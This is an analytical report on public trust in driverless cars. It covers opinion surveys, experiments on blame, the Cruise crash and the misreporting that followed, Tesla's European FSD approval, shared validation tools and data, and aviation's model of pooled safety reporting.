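Most Americans have never been in a driverless car, so they learn about failures mainly from the news. In February 2026, only one adult in 20 said they had ridden in one, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Even that may be an overestimate, because it amounts to about 13 million people, while Waymo, by far the largest operator, had given about 20 million rides in total, many of them to regular customers. Some respondents were probably thinking of cars with driver assistance. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans in a 2023 survey expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision.

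Trusting a driverless car is also different from being willing to ride in one. In January 2025 the American Automobile Association (AAA) found that 61% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust one, according to KQAK's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*. In the same poll, 53% said they wouldn't ride in one, as CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* (2025) reports. So at least a third of drivers didn't trust the cars but didn't rule out a ride.

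People who never ride in driverless cars still share the streets with them, and can vote to keep them out. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, a survey of American adults, 64% said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, about as many as would feel unsafe as a passenger. Other objections concern jobs and inequality, which even a perfect safety record wouldn't address. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analysed a Pew survey of 4,631 adults, and KPBS (2026) reports that about 85% expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, while 46% expected them to widen the income gap. HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars. Here's Why* (2026) notes that the answers date from late 2021, which was before robotaxis had spread to most of their present cities.

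People can also expect a technology without wanting it. Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming—for Everyone Else* reports on a Gallup poll from autumn 2025 in which 31% of respondents expected driverless cars to be common within five years, up from 19% in 2018. Only 19% thought they were likely to own one in the next 20 years.

### Surveys before and after the crashes

AAA has asked American drivers about self-driving cars for about a decade. These are some of its results:

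| Survey | Afraid to ride | Prominent crashes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| October 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Deaths involving Uber and Tesla cars, March 2018 |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| Early 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023 |
| January 2025 | 61% | |

Fear of self-driving cars was falling before the first deaths. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reported that 78% were afraid to ride in one. Within a year, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported that 20 million more drivers would trust one. Fear then rose by ten percentage points in six months, which *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) connects with the deaths involving Uber and Tesla. If AAA surveyed about 1,000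 people each time, the rise was probably real, since chance would rarely change the figure by more than four points.

It also lasted. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports 71% in the following year's survey, and AAA again pointed to recent accidents. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that only 19% would be comfortable with their children or other loved ones riding in a self-driving car.

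The 2023 Cruise crash, in which a car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, was not followed by a similar rise in fear. The first survey after it found slightly less fear. Fear had risen from 55% to 68% earlier that year, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, but AAA published that result in March, seven months before the crash, so the crash can't have caused the rise. AAA attributed the continuing fear to well-publicised incidents, which may have included the Cruise crash.

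Trust has since risen slightly as robotaxi services have grown. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% in AAA's 2024 survey to 13% in its 2025 survey. It is hard to attribute this rise to robotaxis, because they ran in only a few cities and most of the drivers surveyed could not have tried one. A better test would measure opinion in one city before and after a service opened there.

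Pew's surveys seem to show the opposite trend, but their figures are hard to compare. In May 2017, 56% of 4,135 adults said they wouldn't ride in a driverless vehicle, according to The Day's *Opinions toward driverless vehicles split in Pew survey*. In late 2021 it was 62%, but Pew Research Center warns against comparing these two figures directly. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Of these, 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" and 7% answered "extremely" or "very", but people who are uncomfortable may still be willing to ride.

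People's comfort with driverless cars depends on driving conditions, which a single national figure does not show. In an April 2026 survey of 666 adults, Neiss (2026) found that people were most comfortable with the cars where speed limits are low and least comfortable in snow or ice. Developers make similar distinctions when they choose an operational design domain.

### Judging a machine's crash against a person's

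Experiments, unlike surveys, can show whether people judge a machine more harshly than a human driver who does the same thing. Experimenters describe one crash to two groups and change only whether a human or a machine was driving.

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, showed 206 people in the United Kingdom six incidents in words and pictures. Half read that an autonomous system was driving, and half read that an experienced human was. Both drivers were described as having impeccable safety records. People blamed the machine more in five of the six incidents, although the difference accounted for only about 4% of the variation in blame. They also trusted it less afterwards. When the incident ended in a near miss, people did not blame the machine more.

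In the sixth incident, by contrast, people blamed the human more. Passengers had just got off a stopped bus, and one walked out in front of it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people thought a human should have seen this coming. They tested the idea on another 200 people, using two versions of each incident, one with a warning and one without. For example, a pedestrian either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away and steps backwards into the road. People tended to blame the human more when there was a warning and the machine more when there was none, presumably because they expect machines to react faster. The effect was small, and chance could produce one that large about three times in a hundred.

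Judges behave much like other people. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 531 trial judges a case in which a taxi hits a jaywalking woman who has glanced at her phone. In one version, glare from a mirrored building impaired a human driver's vision, and in the other it impaired a self-driving taxi's sensors. The judges assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human driver, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. In the states concerned, the woman receives nothing if she bears more than half of the fault. Under that rule, she would have received some money from 67% of the judges in the self-driving case and 51% in the human one.

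The other 436 judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering, and they awarded more when a self-driving taxi had caused the injuries than when a human driver had caused the same ones. Fault also varied between human drivers. Judges who read about a driver called Brad assigned him 39% of the fault, while those who read about Bonnie assigned her 47%. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between human and machine, although it could be due to chance.

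The results are less consistent when a person and a machine share the driving. The Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes a study of partly automated cars in which people blamed the automation and its maker more than the driver. Zhang and colleagues object that the study described the machine's failure as a malfunction and the human's as inattention, so the wording may have produced the result. Rachlinski and Wistrich review another experiment, in which both the human and the machine made a mistake and people blamed the machine less.

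People can blame a driverless car for a crash even when somebody else caused it. PAVE, a group that promotes public understanding of automated vehicles, summarises research on this by Julian De Freitas and his colleagues. People notice that the occupant wasn't in control, imagine what would have happened if the occupant had been, and conclude that a human would have done better. Developers can't prevent this blame by making their cars drive well, because other drivers will still run into them.

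All these effects come from invented cases, and most are modest. A much larger experiment, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, compares how 6,200 people assign fault and damages for the two kinds of car. Researchers at Seoul National University and Hanyang University finished it in March 2026.

### Does one company's crash harm the others?

Trust spillover is a loss of trust in one developer's system caused by the failure of another developer's. The AAA and Pew surveys can't measure it because they ask about driverless cars in general. The rise in fear in 2018 might mean that people came to distrust every company, or that many now thought of Uber when they heard the question.

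The most relevant experiments concern government services. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In one, a nationally representative group of 300 Americans read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated welfare payments. Those who read about the algorithm then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely a different algorithm was to make mistakes in another place, and the others rated a different person. The average was 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person, a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. A randomly chosen reader from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 60% of the time.

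Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people's belief that algorithms are much alike. When they told participants that each state's algorithm came from a different contractor and had very little in common with the others, the ratings for algorithms and people no longer differed reliably. The same happened when a person made the final decision with an algorithm's help.

Another of the studies compares algorithms with brands. After an algorithm failed, people rated the chance that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, compared with 4.21 for another brand after a brand failed. If this holds for cars, a crash that people blame on "self-driving technology" will do more damage to other companies than one they blame on a particular company's conduct.

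None of the main experiments included a group that read about no failure, so people may have rated algorithms as more error-prone partly because they already thought so. The gap closed when people were told that algorithms differ from one another, which is evidence against this explanation, but that instruction was so explicit that it almost gave them the answer.

Zhang and colleagues' driving experiment offers some support. Before the incidents, they asked participants how much they trusted autonomous vehicles, or human drivers, in general. General trust in autonomous vehicles had a correlation of about 0.6 with trust in the particular autonomous system after the incidents. For human drivers, the equivalent correlation was between 0.1 and 0.3. People seem to judge a human driver by what that person did, but an autonomous car largely by what they think of the technology. However, these cars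 had no brand or reputation, so participants had little else to judge them by.

Regulators have distinguished between companies after a crash. Arizona suspended Uber's road tests after the Tempe crash, but Waymo opened a commercial service near Phoenix in December of the same year. Shariff and colleagues mention threats and attacks on driverless cars after Uber's crash, which may be a sign that public distrust spread to other companies.

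California drew the same distinction in 2023. On 24 October, three weeks after the San Francisco crash, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver and left Waymo's in place. In March 2024 the state's utilities commission allowed Waymo to extend its paid service to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula. Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024, 150,000 by that October and 250,000 by April 2025. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

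One company's failure therefore doesn't have to stop another from growing. But the comparison can't show that Waymo lost nothing, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown without Cruise's crash. Waymo's ride numbers depend on its fleet size and where it may operate, as well as on trust. Cruise's customers also had to find another service. And a robotaxi company needs only a small part of the population as customers, so its rides can increase fivefold while everyone else becomes more afraid. Cruise's closure doesn't reliably measure lost trust either, since General Motors attributed it to the cost of expansion and growing competition.

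### Failure and concealment

The Department of Motor Vehicles took away Cruise's permits because, it said, the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. By the department's account, Cruise showed officials a video on 3 October that ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned from another agency that the car had then moved again with a woman underneath it, and they received the full video on 13 October.

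Cruise said it had played the whole video at the meeting. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play it but had connection problems, and that nobody had pointed out the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive them. Federal authorities were harsher: NHTSA penalized Cruise for the incomplete crash reports, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

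The order of events suggests that the omission mattered, because California let Cruise keep operating after the crash and acted only once officials had seen the rest of the video. But the rest of the video also showed the car dragging the pedestrian, which was much worse than what officials had known about. California might have taken away Cruise's permits the next day if Cruise had pointed out the dragging immediately.

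Other cases don't separate the two effects either, because the companies differ in how much harm they caused as well as in how open they were. Uber did not hide the Tempe crash, and Arizona suspended the company's tests eight days later. Waymo kept operating after its car hit the child in Santa Monica, and it says it contacted NHTSA that day, but the child had only minor injuries.

The concealment's effect on the public is even less clear. By early 2024 newspapers had reported both the dragging and the state's accusation, yet AAA found no rise in fear. Longoni and colleagues' comparison of algorithms with brands suggests one possible reason. Because the story was about executives accused of misleading regulators, people may have blamed Cruise rather than driverless cars in general, though nobody has tested this explanation on driverless cars.

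### Does publishing safety evidence raise trust?

A company that publishes its safety record may want people to trust it more. The public benefits more when its trust matches how safe the cars are, which can mean trusting some cars less.

Public trust currently matches the safety evidence poorly. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens, found that 61% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, while 11% thought a driverless car was safer. People who knew and believed the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers should trust Waymo more.

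The same openness could have the opposite effect for another company. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a commentary, puts Tesla's robotaxi service at about one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so its service appears to crash four times as often. The comparison may be unfair to Tesla because its crash count may include trivial contacts. But Tesla withholds all its crash descriptions as confidential, so outsiders can't filter these contacts out as the IIHS researchers did for Waymo.

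Experiments suggest that people are slow to trust self-driving cars even when the safety statistics are good. Shariff and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a car that avoided 10% of the average driver's crashes, the level at which Kalra and Groves recommended release. This is partly because people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves more highly demanded safer cars.

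In a later experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues tried to correct this belief by telling half of them that most drivers think they are better than average. Those people lowered their rating of their own driving, from safer than 73% of drivers to safer than 61%. They also demanded less of a human driver before they would ride with one, but their demands of a self-driving car did not detectably change. Across the whole experiment, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's study read that the two kinds of car have similar accident rates, and they still assigned more fault to the self-driving car.

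Shariff and colleagues think that advertising safety can backfire. They cite Koehler and Gershoff's research on betrayal, which people feel when something meant to protect them harms them. Participants chose a vaccine that failed 2% of the time over one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. They accepted almost twice the total risk to avoid betrayal. A company that promises to end 90% of road deaths may therefore lose more trust after a fatal crash than one that promised nothing.

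However, none of these experiments tested the effect of a published record that includes the failures, which is different from a promise. Researchers could do so by showing one group the real crash record of a company whose cars are safer than human drivers, and another group the record of a company whose cars are more dangerous. Trust would rise in the first group and fall in the second if people were using the evidence, but it would rise in both if the records were working as advertisements.

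## Which validation tools and data are shared today?

Besides publishing crash records, a company could share its test methods, the situations it tests in, or its whole argument for releasing the system. The table divides the possibilities into six kinds.

| What a company could share | Example | What a recipient learns about its system |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | A search for the most likely failure | Nothing, since the same method works on any system |
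| Software and simulators | A simulated laser scanner in rain | Little from a general simulator, but a company's own may reveal its sensors and their limits |
| Scenarios | A child runs out from behind a parked van | Which situations the company has met or worries about |
| Metrics with pass marks | The car must stop for anyone who steps out 40 metres ahead | How well the company expects its car to drive |
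| Incident and mileage data | Crash recordings, and miles driven in each city | How often the car fails and, from detailed recordings, what its software perceived |
| Complete safety cases | The full argument for driving in one district without a driver | Most of the design, its known weaknesses and the objections nobody has resolved |

Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed 12 people who work with recordings of crashes and near misses at companies developing autonomous vehicles. They concluded that the recordings contain knowledge about the machine-learning models and infrastructure a company uses to make its cars safer. A rival could see, for example, which moments the company's engineers thought worth keeping and how they labelled them.

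### Algorithms and software

Most of the search methods described earlier are public, and many come with free software. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, describes three packages that he released while at Stanford. Their MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell them, provided they keep the copyright notice. One package runs adaptive stress testing with a choice of search algorithms. Another contains versions of the cross-entropy method for slow simulators. The third searches a large set of test data for the items most likely to make a system fail. When Moss tried it on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, the network misread about 24% of the images the package picked, compared with 6% of images picked at random.

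An engineer uses the stress-testing package by writing a few short functions around the company's own simulator that advance the simulation, return the probability of what just happened, and report how close the run came to failure. Everything runs on the company's computers, so Stanford learns nothing about the system. But the package doesn't include a simulator of the company's car or a disturbance model for its streets, and these are usually harder to build than the search.

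There is some evidence that developers use this software. With support from GE Aviation, Moss applied it to a component of a commercial flight management system still in development. The component predicts a flight path from a list of waypoints. The software searched for waypoints that produced a faulty path, such as one whose pieces didn't join up, and the engineers received the failures it found before the system entered service. Moss also lists free falsification tools from other groups, including S-TaLiRo, Breach and FalStar.

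The theory is just as easy to obtain. *Algorithms for Validation* is a textbook by four researchers from the Stanford group. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and colleagues offer a free preview of it on the same website as two earlier MIT Press textbooks.

The best-known open driving simulator is CARLA, which the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona, Intel and the Toyota Research Institute introduced in 2017. It supplies towns, traffic, weather, and simulated cameras and laser scanners, and its code has an MIT licence. Researchers use CARLA heavily, but a developer who wanted to use CARLA results as evidence for release would still have to show that the simulated sensors match its own.

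Companies share less of their own simulators. In 2023 Waymo released Waymax, which replays and alters recorded traffic, for non-commercial research. Waymax represents road users as moving boxes and doesn't generate camera images or laser scans, so it can test planning software but not perception.

Free software also needs someone to maintain it. LG released an open driving simulator, SVL, and stopped developing it at the start of 2022. Anyone can still copy the code, but teams that had built their tests around SVL had to maintain it themselves or switch to another simulator.

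### Scenarios and pass marks

Two companies can exchange a scenario only if their simulators can both read it. OpenSCENARIO, a format from the standards organisation ASAM, makes this possible. One version of the format lists the road users, their starting positions and the events that trigger each manoeuvre. A file might specify that a van pulls out when the test car is 30 metres away. A newer version lets an engineer describe a range of situations, such as any vehicle pulling out at any distance between 10 and 50 metres, from which software generates individual tests. A companion format, OpenDRIVE, describes the road itself. The specifications are free to download. CARLA can run OpenSCENARIO files, and so can esmini, an open-source player that began in a research project involving Volvo Cars.

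Safety Pool is a large collection of scenarios that the University of Warwick's engineering department WMG and the company Deepen AI opened in 2021. The scenarios come from sources such as accident records and hazard analyses, and each is labelled by road layout, weather and other conditions so that developers can pick those that fit their operational design domain. Users have to register. The founders designed the collection as an exchange, in which organisations that contribute scenarios gain access to those of others. Developers seldom publish the scenarios they test, so it is hard to tell how much Safety Pool influences the cars on the road.

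A shared scenario is also an incomplete test. It may not include how often the situation occurs in real driving, which a developer needs to estimate the probability of failure. And a scenario that one company found difficult may be easy for another company's car, which has different sensors and fails in different situations.

Companies publish recorded driving too, but Sandhaus and colleagues report that most of it is ordinary driving rather than dangerous situations. Waymo's open motion dataset, for example, contains more than 100,000 clips of 20 seconds each, under a licence that excludes commercial use. Other developers most need the dangerous and unusual situations, because object detectors can miss most of the objects in them. When researchers tested detectors on CODA, a public collection of unusual objects and situations from real roads, average recall, a measure of how many objects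 a detector finds, fell as low as 12.8%.

Pass marks are public where a regulator has written them down. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, includes a model of a reference driver. When another car cuts in, this driver starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising the danger and brakes at up to 0.774 times the force of gravity. The automated car has to avoid any collision that this driver would avoid. Most driving has no such agreed model. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists the assumptions that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. Whoever applies the standard chooses the numbers, so two companies can follow it and require very different gaps between cars.

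### What the law makes companies report

The NHTSA order behind the IIHS study has required crash reports since 2021, both for driverless cars and for cars with advanced driver assistance. Under looser rules that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days instead of one to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or sets off an airbag. They report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly, and only if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A crash involving driver assistance no longer has to be reported just because the car was towed.

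These changes reduce paperwork about minor damage, but make crash counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. A company's monthly total could fall because its cars drove better or because some of its crashes no longer have to be reported.

Under California's own rules, a company testing there must file a yearly disengagement report, which also gives its test miles, and must report within ten days any collision that causes injury or property damage. The state's utilities commission collects separate quarterly reports from companies that carry passengers. In April 2025 the Department of Motor Vehicles proposed collecting reports of other events, including hard braking and cars that stop and can't move, which would cover some of the blocked streets that crash reports miss.

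The biggest gap in the federal data is mileage. If two companies each report 20 crashes in a year, but one drove 20 million miles and the other drove two million, the second has ten times the crash rate, and the federal data doesn't show the difference. For human drivers, the government estimates miles driven as well as counting crashes. The federal order doesn't require companies to report miles, which is why Teoh and colleagues had a crash rate for Waymo but not for Cruise. A company with a poor record therefore has a reason to withhold its mileage, and the companies that publish theirs may not be typical.

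The reports also leave out much of the information an engineer needs to learn from a crash. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, even the most comprehensive public datasets on autonomous-vehicle crashes lack the exact time, the speed at impact and detailed records of how the vehicles moved. European rules require event data recorders in new cars with higher levels of automation, but the recorders don't capture the location or the surrounding traffic. An engineer at another company could learn that a car hit a cyclist, but not whether its software failed to detect the cyclist or detected them and braked too late, two faults that need different tests.

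Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep parts of their submissions confidential. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that NHTSA asked Tesla 21 questions about its new robotaxi, the Cybercab. Tesla answered, but the public version of its answers contains no information.

### Tesla and the Dutch regulator

Complete safety cases are the least available of the six kinds. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the framework of claims behind its safety case but not all the evidence for those claims. Such evidence may stay private even when a system needs approval before sale, as with Tesla's application in the Netherlands.

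The application was for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a person watches the road and remains responsible. European rules allow hands-free systems of this kind only on motorways, so Tesla needed a special exemption to use FSD in towns. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026 and then asked the European Union to extend it to every member state.

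RDW has not published its evaluation. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) used a public-records request to obtain correspondence between RDW and Tesla for *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret*, a Reuters investigation from August. The correspondence showed that Tesla had pressed the regulator since late 2024 to keep documents about the safety review secret.

*Sous la pression de Tesla, les régulateurs européens gardent secrètes les données* (Kirkham and Mannes), the French version of the story, describes an exchange from April 2025. A Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would never release a particular document and to explain how it would shield the document from public-records requests. The employee wrote that Tesla could give RDW no further information until this was settled. RDW replied that this shouldn't be a problem because manufacturers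 can always ask for an exemption.

RDW says it has a duty to protect information specific to a manufacturer. It told Reuters that it had not hidden anything at Tesla's request and makes its own decisions about trade secrets. It said it had tested the system extensively on closed tracks and public roads, but did not say how it had measured safety. In April it called FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems, but in June it said only that FSD was at least as safe as them. It published no data to support either claim. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions.

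Specialists in European vehicle-safety rules told Reuters that RDW was withholding far too much. Oliver Carsten of the University of Leeds, who helped develop the European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to keep the test details and results from the public. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected that the public has to take it on trust that the authorities have done their job.

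Some of the material, such as documents on how the software works, probably deserves protection. But RDW could presumably publish how far its testers drove, how often they had to intervene and what counted as a pass without revealing Tesla's code. Kirkham and Mannes report that RDW did not explain how its test details or conclusions could expose commercially sensitive information. Authorities in six other European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, also refused to release data on the system.

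### Tesla's own statistics

Because the official evaluation was secret, the public had to rely mainly on Tesla's figures. Reuters' *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* examined the company's claim that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers and found several invalid comparisons. Tesla counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with a national crash rate that includes much milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks recent safety features. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the result misleading marketing.

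The first mistake can greatly distort a comparison. In Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, injury crashes are more than twice as common as airbag crashes. A company that compared its airbag crash rate with the human injury crash rate would therefore appear more than twice as safe as human drivers, even if its cars drove exactly as people do.

In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given such figures to RDW and to Swedish regulators. *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval. *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (NL Times, 2026) reports that RDW denied Tesla had supplied misleading data. RDW also told Reuters that it had not relied on Tesla's statistics. Norway's road authority, which saw some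 of the Dutch data, said they didn't match the figures on Tesla's website, which made the cars look safer. That supports RDW's claim that it used other evidence, but it also means the public saw more favorable figures than the regulators did.

Tesla released some of the evidence in September, before a possible European vote. TecnoAndroid's *Tesla prepara il voto UE sulla FSD* (2026) describes the published dashboard, which Tesla had given to all member states in April. The dashboard compares FSD with manual driving in Tesla's own cars, so older vehicles don't skew the comparison. Serious crashes were 45% less frequent with FSD on motorways and 50% less frequent in cities. But drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may do so when driving is easy. The figures also cover the software and an attentive person together, so they don't measure how safely the software drives alone.

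The dashboard also lists 230,000 scenario tests with a success rate of about 98%. That leaves around 4,600 failures, and a reader would need the scenarios and their pass criteria to know whether these were late indicator signals or collisions. Tesla's engineering vehicles drove 1.6 million kilometres, or about a million miles, without a crash. That is less than the 1.6 million crash-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculate are needed even to show that a car has no more reported crashes than human drivers.

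Autoblog.nl's *Tesla maakt doorslaggevende reden voor goedkeuring FSD in Nederland openbaar* reports that Tesla's release covers eight studies, not all the tests, and suggests that Tesla may have chosen the favourable ones. Outsiders can't check this while the rest stays secret.

A later Reuters investigation raised questions about the tests' independence. UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands*, which relays the news site Electrek's account of the investigation, reports that Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill from RDW and wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an inspector present. RDW proposed watching some of the tests remotely. It maintains that such dealings don't affect its independence. Seven researchers who reviewed the method of Tesla's European study criticised its small sample and its use of indirect signs of danger, such as hard braking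 and honking. They said the study didn't prove that the system prevents crashes or deaths.

By late November, 12 EU countries allowed the system, according to Tesla Mag's *Avec possibilité de vote* (2026). EU-wide approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the population, and those 12 have 28.6%. The Commission moved the next discussion to 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, is possible at that meeting. The Commission wants further safety changes first, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The voting governments can see at least some of the evidence, but other road users can see only what Tesla has chosen to publish.

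### How aviation pools its data

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to pass the warning to TWA.

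In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send reports of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before adding the reports to a public database. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Many airlines later added their own reporting programmes, in which representatives of the company, the union and the FAA review each report together.

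The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) began in 2007 and combines many of these sources. Airlines contribute staff reports and data from flight recorders, and the FAA adds records such as radar tracks. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the analysis. If three of an airline's crews approach one airport too fast, the airline can't tell from its own data whether its training or the approach route is the cause. If crews from ten other airlines have the same trouble there, the route is more likely. An airline can compare itself with the combined figures but can't look up a named competitor's data.

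Several conditions made this possible. Staff could report their own mistakes without expecting punishment. The FAA also agreed not to use data from approved flight-recorder programmes for enforcement against airlines, except in criminal or deliberate cases. Congress exempted companies' voluntarily submitted safety information from public-records requests. Flight recorders measure much the same things on every airliner, so the data are easy to combine. Airlines also buy their aircraft from the same few manufacturers, and an airline's recordings mostly reveal how its crews fly, not how to build a competing aircraft. A robotaxi company often develops the software it operates, so its recordings can reveal how to build a competing system as well as how its vehicles drive.

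ASIAS also isn't a model for informing the public, because outsiders can't see the pooled data. This confidentiality helps persuade airlines to take part. A similar programme for driverless cars could help companies learn from one another's failures while leaving passengers and independent researchers no better informed.

Collecting data also doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In its preliminary report, the NTSB found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the records before the collision,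 but the helicopter route stayed open.

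## Should validation methods be shared?

Developers of driverless cars can already use the same public search algorithms, but most of them keep their scenarios, crash recordings and safety cases to themselves. Sharing more of this material could save lives if one company's discovery leads another to fix its cars. Sharing could also hurt the company that made the discovery, and some tests become less useful once everyone knows them.

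### The case for sharing

Moss released his validation software for anyone to use because he regards validation as "collaborative and non-competitive". His main reason is that safer systems benefit everyone. Open software also lets other researchers reproduce a result and apply the method to a new system.

Mohammad Musa and Muhammad Zain Khawaja propose sharing much more in Mobility Engineering's *Open Safety is the Shortcut to Safer ADAS/AD*. They want the whole industry to have:

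- a library of scenarios, including rare ones, with precise descriptions
- metrics with published pass marks that fit each operational design domain
- test harnesses, which run the same scenario in different simulators and record the results
- audit records in a standard format that a regulator can read

Companies would keep their driving software, training data and data collection methods to themselves. When a car encountered a rare event on the road, its developer would turn the event into a scenario without personal information and add it to the library, along with a test that others could run.

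Musa is chief executive of Deepen AI, which helped found the Safety Pool scenario collection, and Khawaja works on open-source driving software for the Autoware Foundation. Both organisations stand to gain if carmakers adopt shared tools, and neither runs a robotaxi fleet whose secrets it would have to give up. Musa and Khawaja may still be right, but they offer no measurements of the time, money or lives sharing would save.

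### What sharing could achieve

Without sharing, companies waste effort duplicating each other's work. An engineer whom Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed said "it's crazy how many autonomous cars drive around" the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Suppose ten companies each spend $20 million a year building similar scenarios and test software. A shared version that cost $40 million a year would save them a total of $160 million a year. But each company would still have to test its own car, and test it again when its software changed, because one car's results don't show another's failure rate.

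Sharing could also help companies learn about rare events sooner. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once every 10 million miles, and ten companies each drive 5 million miles a year. A company working alone would take two years on average to encounter it. If all ten share what they find, the average wait falls to about ten weeks.

This works only if the first company notices the event and describes it in a way the others can use. Waymo's school bus fault came from an interaction between two parts of its own software. Other companies don't have that software, but they could still test their cars with a bus that keeps its stop arm out for a full minute. None of the engineers in Sandhaus and colleagues' study reported using outside recordings of dangerous events to design their cars. That may be because few such recordings exist or because they aren't much help.

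Shared tests would make results easier to compare, though less so than Musa and Khawaja suggest. They expect one scenario file to produce the same behaviour in every simulator, but if two simulators model tyres differently, a car may stop just short of a pedestrian in one and hit them in the other.

The mobile phone industry has dealt with a similar problem. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019) describes the Global Certification Forum, an industry body that tests whether phones work with different networks. It normally adopts a new test only after two separate organisations have shown they can run it. The number of compulsory tests for 3G phones grew from tens to thousands over several quarters, so competitors can agree on large numbers of tests. Koopman and colleagues warn that the comparison is inexact, partly because phones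 do a more limited job and aren't safety-critical.

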